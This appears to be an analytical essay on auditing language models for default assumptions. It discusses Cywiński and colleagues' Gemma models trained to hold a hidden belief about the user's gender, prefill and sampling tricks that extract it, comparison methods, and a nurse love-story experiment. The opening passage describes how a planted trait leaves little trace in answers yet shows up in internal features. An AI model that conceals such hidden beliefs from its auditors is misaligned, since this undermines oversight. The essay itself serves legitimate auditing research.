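The auditor did little better than a coin toss when it had only the answers, which fits the failure Kempf and colleagues found. It was right 85.4% of the time with the feature descriptions. The assumption was therefore active while the model wrote about desks and posture, even though it left almost no sign in the text. It does no harm in such an answer, but it would matter if the same user asked about iron.

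In Cywiński and colleagues' tests, feature descriptions helped the auditor more than individual words did when the secret was the user's gender. They write that individual words helped more, but that holds only for the other secrets they tested, such as a hidden word.

Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor that the secret was the user's gender and gave it two options, so this was not open discovery. The instructions for filtering the features also listed what to keep, including pronouns, gendered titles and references to gender roles. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which gives an agent tools for examining a model's internal activity, uses nearly the same instructions for its own test on gender. In Peng and colleagues' terms, gender was a known concept here, and the features still worked well. Without a hint, the auditor would have had to pick out gender in the 200 descriptions from everything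 else that was active in a conversation about posture. Neither Kempf and colleagues nor Cywiński and colleagues tried that.

The control's 50.0% average shows that the auditor's success came from the training, but it can't show what Gemma assumed about the user beforehand. Suppose ordinary Gemma tends to assume the user is a woman, so the auditor always guesses "female" from its features. That guess would be right for every answer by the female version and wrong for every answer by the male one, for an average of 50%. The average would be the same if ordinary Gemma always assumed a man or assumed nothing.

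Simpler methods did even better when the question was about gender itself. When Cywiński and colleagues started the model's answer with a statement that it would now reveal the user's gender, the model usually completed the sentence, and the auditor guessed correctly about 95% of the time. When they had the model write the user's next message instead, the auditor was right almost 98% of the time. The wording of the answer's opening made a large difference, with success rates from 45% to 88% across ten versions in preliminary tests.

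All ten openings mention gender. A researcher who doesn't know which assumption to look for could start the model's answer with "I am assuming that you", collect a few hundred completions and count the assumptions that follow. The model might list common assumptions about users rather than its own, as it might if she asked it outright, so she would have to check each one against its ordinary answers.

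### Assumptions that both models share

A comparison also can't find an assumption that both models make, however good the prompts are. This follows from the subtraction. For two models A and B, the comparison measures

$$p_A(a \mid x) - p_B(a \mid x)$$

which is near zero when both models fill in the value a equally often, whether that is 2% of the time or 98%. Here are invented results for two models that each write 100 recipes:

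| The recipe | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs an oven | 90 | 91 | 1 |
| Needs a fridge | 96 | 95 | 1 |
| Gives quantities in cups | 80 | 15 | 65 |

A report on these two models would mention the cups but not the oven or the fridge. Measuring in cups is a minor annoyance to a cook who owns scales, while assuming an oven makes nearly every recipe unusable for someone who cooks on a single gas ring.

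A planted assumption can hide this weakness of comparing models, because the test supplies an ideal model to compare against, the same model before the training that planted the assumption. No such model exists for a default picked up from the original training data. Another company's model has learned from much of the same text, and an older model from the same company probably has too. Jiang and colleagues could see which habits grew from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, but their trends would not reveal an assumption that all those models made equally often.

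Jiang and colleagues also looked for patterns within a single collection, by finding features that occur together more often than chance would predict. In a set of internet comments, they found that offensive language tends to occur together with mentions of race, gender and religion. This doesn't need a second model, but it can't find a universal assumption either. For features i and j, their measure depends on

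$$\log \frac{p(i, j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}$$

If j is active in every text, then p(j) is 1 and p(i, j) equals p(i), so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. For example, if an oven appears in every recipe, it is not associated with any particular kind of recipe.

Changing what a model's text is compared with can stop a shared default from cancelling out. The program only needs two collections of text, and both can come from the same model. Jiang and colleagues compared Gemini's answers to coding problems with and without the line "You are being evaluated", and found that the line made the answers more structured and formal. A researcher could compare answers to a bare request with answers to the same request plus a fact about the user, as in tests with paired prompts. They could also use Cywiński and colleagues' two versions of Gemma, one of which assumes the user is female and the other male.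 If ordinary Gemma's answers to questions about health or clothes are closer to the female version's, it leans towards assuming a female user.

Human writing is the most obvious text to compare with a model's, and it would reveal some defaults, as it did with the lighthouses in stories. But comparing recipes would again miss the assumption that the user has an oven, because most published recipes assume one too. Recipes from people who cook on one gas ring would reveal it, but the researcher would have to think of such people before collecting their recipes.

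## A love story about a nurse, and whether categories can be avoided

A researcher can get a second set of texts to compare with a model's answers by writing the first few words of the answer herself and having the same model continue. Rios-Sialer (2026) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. The model wrote love stories about a nurse, and the openings showed what it assumed about the nurse and the couple. Rios-Sialer also argues that measuring how varied a model's writing is requires choosing which differences count. If that is right, open discovery also needs categories.

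### Writing the model's first words

The request is for one short, realistic paragraph about a nurse in love, with named characters. It doesn't specify whether the nurse is a man or a woman, or whom the nurse loves.

Some companies let developers supply the start of the model's answer, and the model then continues as if it had written those words. Cywiński and colleagues used this to make a model complete a sentence about the user's gender. Here the supplied words only open a scene, and the assumption shows in how the model goes on. Rios-Sialer compared five conditions:

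- no opening
- "At the altar, the nurse and"
- the same words followed by "his partner"
- the same words followed by "her partner"
- the same words followed by "their partner"

Each condition has 200 randomly sampled stories and one generated by always picking the most probable next word. The opening that stops before the pronoun is an important control because the altar implies a wedding. Comparing "his partner" with the bare request would mix the effect of the pronoun with that of the wedding.

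Three LLM judges (Claude Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered four yes-or-no questions about every story: whether the character described as "the nurse" is a man, whether that character is a woman, whether the story depicts a different-sex couple, and whether it depicts a same-sex couple. The judges had to answer "no" if the text was unclear. A story's score on each question is the share of judges that answered yes.

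### The average profile and the distance from it

Rios-Sialer calls the four average scores the *system barycenter*, after the term for a centre of mass. For question i and N stories, the average is

$$\bar{\alpha}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \alpha_i(y_k)$$

where α_i(y_k) is the score of the k-th story. If the judges always agreed, this would simply be the share of stories with a given value, worked out for four values at once.

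The *deviance* of a story measures how far its own scores are from the average ones:

$$\partial(y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bigl(\alpha_i(y) - \bar{\alpha}_i\bigr)^2}$$

The *expected deviance* is the average of this number over all the stories in a condition. It is low when nearly every story has the same profile.

With no opening, the average scores are 0.017 for a male nurse, 0.726 for a female nurse, 0.990 for a different-sex couple and 0.000 for a same-sex couple. Take a story in which a nurse called Sarah falls in love with Marcus, and suppose all the judges read it that way. Its scores are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so its deviance is

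$$\sqrt{\frac{0.017^2 + 0.274^2 + 0.010^2 + 0^2}{4}} \approx 0.14$$

If the nurse is Marcus and he falls in love with Daniel, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the deviance is 0.93.

### What the openings changed

| Opening | Male nurse | Female nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple | Expected deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | 0.726 | 0.990 | 0.000 | 0.319 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.023 | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.033 | 0.225 |
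| … "his partner" | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.683 | 0.199 | 0.622 |
| … "her partner" | 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| … "their partner" | 0.035 | 0.791 | 0.899 | 0.007 | 0.376 |

The numbers in the last column are too large for the formula. The average scores in the first row limit the expected deviance there to at most 0.24, whatever the individual stories look like, but the published figure is 0.319. All five figures would be possible if the calculation left out the division by four, which would double them. The conditions would still be in the right order.

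With no opening, almost every story is about a man and a woman, and no judge found a same-sex couple in any of the 201. (The true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.)

The pronouns work like the paired additions "we have an oven" and "we have no oven". Adding "his" to the altar opening changes all four scores, but adding "her" changes them only a little, because the model was going to write about a woman anyway. We would expect this pattern when a female nurse is the default.

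The same-sex score also rises from 0.033 to 0.199 with "his partner", although the phrase doesn't specify the partner's gender. Rios-Sialer takes this as a sign that the model associates male nurses with same-sex relationships. The model may instead associate same-sex relationships with any man who has a "partner", since many people would write "wife" if the partner were a woman. The word "partner" alone can't fully explain the rise, because "her partner" left the same-sex score at 0.007. But the experiment includes no other profession, so it can't show that nursing matters. Testing the same opening with an engineer would help to settle this.

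In nine stories, the judges' combined reading was that the nurse is a woman, even though the opening says "his". The model usually did this by making "his" refer to someone else. In one, Marcus comes to the hospital with appendicitis, and Sarah is the nurse who looks after him. Rios-Sialer had included "their partner" as another option, but the model mostly treated "their" as referring to the couple and wrote about Sarah and Marcus again.

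These results describe what the model writes after each opening, but not how often it would write that opening on its own. Anthropic's interface doesn't provide word probabilities, so Rios-Sialer estimated them from how much each opening changes the average profile. By this estimate, the model would write "her partner" 81% of the time and "his partner" 19%. The 19% is probably too high, because the male score was only 0.023 when the opening stopped before the pronoun.

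### Is "her partner" less varied than no opening?

The opening "Her partner" has an expected deviance of 0.035, far below the 0.319 with no opening. Rios-Sialer concludes that stating the default makes the stories more uniform, but most of the drop seems to come from the labelling.

With no opening, the female score is 0.726 and the male score 0.017, so in about a quarter of the judgements the nurse is neither. The judges also disagree a lot, with GPT-5 finding a female nurse in 86% of the stories and Claude Opus in 60%. The most probable story shows how this can happen. Sarah has worked in intensive care for six years when Marcus, a respiratory therapist, joins her unit. Two judges classified the nurse as a woman because the story calls Sarah "she" throughout, but Gemini did not, presumably because the story never uses the word "nurse".

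"At the altar, the nurse and her partner" supplies both the word and the gender, so the judges have little to disagree about. On the question about the couple, the two conditions are nearly the same, at 0.990 and 0.992. The model already assumed a man and a woman nearly always, so the opening could hardly make that assumption more frequent.

### What this says about couples and households

The model filled in the couple the same way 99% of the time, so the default is strong. It is also unmarked, because a phrase like "her partner, David" can introduce the man without comment. A reader who wasn't looking for a default would notice nothing unusual in a single story.

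Most real couples are also a man and a woman, so the question is how far 99% is from a reasonable share. No federal survey of US nurses asks about sexual orientation. Rios-Sialer therefore used the highest published estimates, in which 41.8% of male nurses and 12% of female ones identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual. The nurses had volunteered for that survey, so the figures are probably too high. If 13% of nurses are men, they give

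$$0.418 \times 0.13 + 0.12 \times 0.87 \approx 0.16$$

as an upper limit for the share of same-sex couples. The real share must be lower, partly because many bisexual people have a partner of a different sex. But even a quarter of that limit would mean about eight stories in 201, and the model wrote none.

By the same estimates, the gap is larger for women. The same-sex score for "his partner" is about half the 41.8% estimated for male nurses, while the score for "her partner" is less than a tenth of the 12% estimated for female nurses. A discussion of the stories that focuses on male nurses can easily overlook the missing female couples.

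The four questions cover only a small part of the assumptions about a household that a story can contain. Rios-Sialer published many of the stories in full, including a random story and the most probable one for each condition, and the nine in which the nurse became a woman despite the word "his". The couple doesn't have a child or share a home with a relative in any of these 19 stories. This is weak evidence of a default, because a paragraph about a courtship has little room for children, but an audit limited to gender and the sexes of the couple would miss such a default.

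The stories also have patterns that the scores don't measure. In the stories without an opening, the nurse is almost always called Sarah, and she nearly always ends up with someone called Marcus. They meet by chance during a hospital shift, one of them brings the other coffee, and their love is quiet and steady.

The experiment used one request and one model, which is now several generations old. The request may also have encouraged the default by asking for a "realistic" story, which a writer could easily take to mean a typical one. Repeating the experiment without that word, with several professions and on current models, would show how general the 99% figure is.

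### The argument that somebody has to choose

Rios-Sialer chose the four questions before reading the stories, so this was a closed-list audit. The paper defends such a choice as unavoidable. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A set of stories is varied if the stories differ, so measuring variety requires a rule for when two stories count as different.
2. Different rules give different answers. "Man bites dog" has the same grammar as "Dog bites man", but in meaning Rios-Sialer places it nearer to "Esta loco", Spanish for "he's crazy".
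3. No single rule combines all the others.
4. Anyone who measures variety therefore uses one rule out of many, and the result holds only relative to that rule.
5. Which differences matter depends on the setting and on who is affected, so the people with a stake in the result should choose the axes.

The nurse stories support the fourth step better than the dog example does. With all four questions, the stories without an opening are more varied than those that start "At the altar, the nurse and" (0.319 against 0.225). Removing the question about whether the nurse is a woman reverses this order, even though the stories are the same. One can work out from the published scores that the expected deviance is then at most about 0.03 without an opening and at least 0.05 with the altar opening.

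One reply to the third step is that a researcher could avoid choosing a rule by using every possible rule at once and weighting them equally.

### Three stories and eight classes

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that this doesn't work. His result is known as the *ugly duckling theorem*, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Here are three invented stories:

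- A: Sarah, a nurse, marries Marcus.
- B: Sarah, a nurse, marries David.
- C: Daniel, a nurse, marries Marcus.

Most readers would say that A and B are the most alike. To check this without favouring any category, we can list every class that can be formed from the three stories. Each story is either in a class or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes.

| Stories in the class | What they have in common |
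|---|---|
| None | – |
| A | Sarah marries Marcus |
| B | Sarah marries David |
| C | Two men marry |
| A and B | The nurse is a woman |
| A and C | Somebody marries Marcus |
| B and C | A character's name starts with D |
| A, B and C | A nurse gets married |

Stories A and B are together in two classes, "the nurse is a woman" and "a nurse gets married". A and C are also together in two, and so are B and C. Every pair is equally similar. With n stories there are 2ⁿ classes, and every pair shares

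$$2^{\,n-2}$$

of them, so a larger collection doesn't help.

The natural objection is that a name starting with D is a silly thing to compare. It probably is, but someone who ignores it has given it less weight than the nurse's gender. If w(K) is the weight of class K, the similarity of two stories is the sum of the weights of the classes that contain both:

$$s(A, B) = \sum_{K \,\ni\, A,\,B} w(K)$$

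If every class has a weight of 1, each pair scores 2. If "the nurse is a woman" has a weight of 10 instead, A and B score 11 and the other pairs still score 2. The familiar judgement returns only because somebody raised that weight.

Some weights can still be better than others under the theorem. A researcher who wants to know whether gay readers ever find couples like themselves in the stories has a reason to compare the partners' sexes, but no reason to compare their initials. That reason comes from her purpose, not from the stories themselves.

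### Goodman's luggage

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, made much the same point about ordinary judgements. At an airport check-in, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. Which two suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Goodman thought this made similarity of little use in philosophy or science.

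Later psychologists accepted the observation but rejected the conclusion. In 1977 Amos Tversky proposed a formula in which shared features make two things more similar, features that only one of them has make them less similar, and each feature is weighted by how noticeable it is in the situation. Such a measure can be exact and still depend on context. It answers the complaint that similarity is too vague for science, but it does not contradict the theorem, because the researcher has to supply the features and their weights.

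Tversky also described how people comparing a set of European countries give little weight to the fact that they are all in Europe. Adding a country from another continent makes being European noticeable and changes how similar the original countries seem. The 201 stories without an opening are like the all-European set. Nearly all are about a man and a woman, so this feature doesn't help a reader tell them apart, and it stands out only when a story about Marcus and Daniel is added.

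### Weights that nobody wrote down

Supporters of open discovery have a good reply to Rios-Sialer. A sparse autoencoder learns tens of thousands of features from text, so the researcher doesn't have to write a list of axes. An *embedding*, which turns a whole text into a list of numbers so that similar texts end up close together, also has a built-in measure of similarity. Both methods supply the weights that the theorem requires without the auditor choosing them.

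People also sort things without writing down any weights. The philosopher Quine (1969) suggested that we expect the next emerald to be green because green emeralds seem similar to us. He admitted that this sense of similarity is subjective and of doubtful scientific standing, but people manage to use it.

This reply defeats the fifth step of the argument but not the first four, which only require that some weighting exists. The fifth requires people to choose the axes, and a learned weighting shows that an audit can run without that choice. Rios-Sialer's definitions allow for this, since a "structure" in the paper is any function that scores a text from 0 to 1, and a learned feature can do that.

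But the weights still depend on human choices. An embedding places two texts close together if its training rewarded that, and the training depends on which texts the developers collected and what task they set. Using embeddings can also require further choices, as in one of Rios-Sialer's own examples. To measure whether a model writes like a young person or an old one, a researcher averages the embeddings of many texts by each group and checks which average a new text is closer to. She never defines a young style, but she has to decide who counts as young and collect the texts.

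Features can also miss whatever is common to all their training data. Suppose a researcher trained a sparse autoencoder only on the nurse stories. Every active feature adds to the network's loss, but the constant term b_dec, which the network adds to every reconstruction, does not. Whatever is the same in all the stories can go into that constant. The network would therefore probably not learn a feature for a man and a woman in love, though it might well learn one that distinguishes David from Marcus. A network trained on more varied text wouldn't have this problem with couples, but it could have it with anything that nearly all of that text shares.

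The tools also give different categories for the same fact. Of the two methods that Kempf and colleagues tested, one reported more tables and the other more vertical bars. The categories came from the methods, not from the answers.

A researcher could directly test how much depends on the training with fairly little work. They could take 1,000 stories and several embeddings trained on different collections of text, then use each embedding to find the most similar other story for every story in the set. If the matches were mostly the same across embeddings, the exact training data would matter little. Agreement would be weaker evidence if all the collections came from the same part of the internet, so at least one should come from a very different set of writers.

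### Does it matter if the findings can be checked?

Once a finding has been proposed, it matters very little where its categories came from. If a learned feature suggests that the nurse is usually called Sarah, a researcher can generate 200 new stories and count the Sarahs. The accuracy of the count doesn't depend on whether the idea came from a feature or a colleague. Peng and colleagues rely on this when they argue that an imperfect feature can still be a good source of ideas.

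Checking is necessary because similarity can suggest categories that don't exist. Goodman gave the example of three discs. One is half red and half blue, the next half blue and half yellow, and the last half red and half yellow. Any two share a colour, but no colour is on all three. A program that groups texts by similarity can produce a cluster like this, and a language model asked to name the common theme will probably name one anyway. Searching new texts for that theme would expose the mistake.

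The check also needs a category, though the researcher writes this one down. Names are easy to count, but the share of female nurses in the stories without an opening ranged from 60% to 86% depending on the judge. To settle on a number, the researcher would first have to decide whether a woman who works in intensive care counts as "the nurse" if she is never called a nurse in the story.

A check also cannot recover a default that the search never suggested, such as a home without children, or one that nobody thinks is worth investigating. Many readers would find it too obvious to follow up a report that the nurse's partner is a man, but they would be amused to see the name Marcus for the hundredth time and would start counting how often it appears.

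Rios-Sialer's call for stakeholders to choose the axes is therefore most useful as an addition to learned features, since people who don't fit a default are more likely to notice it. A nurse who asks for a story about herself and her girlfriend knows what the model left out. But the lists that stakeholders choose also have gaps. Rios-Sialer points out that members of minorities sometimes prefer not to be visible, for their own protection, and suggests that researchers ask for their consent, so some axes may be missing because the people concerned wanted them left off.
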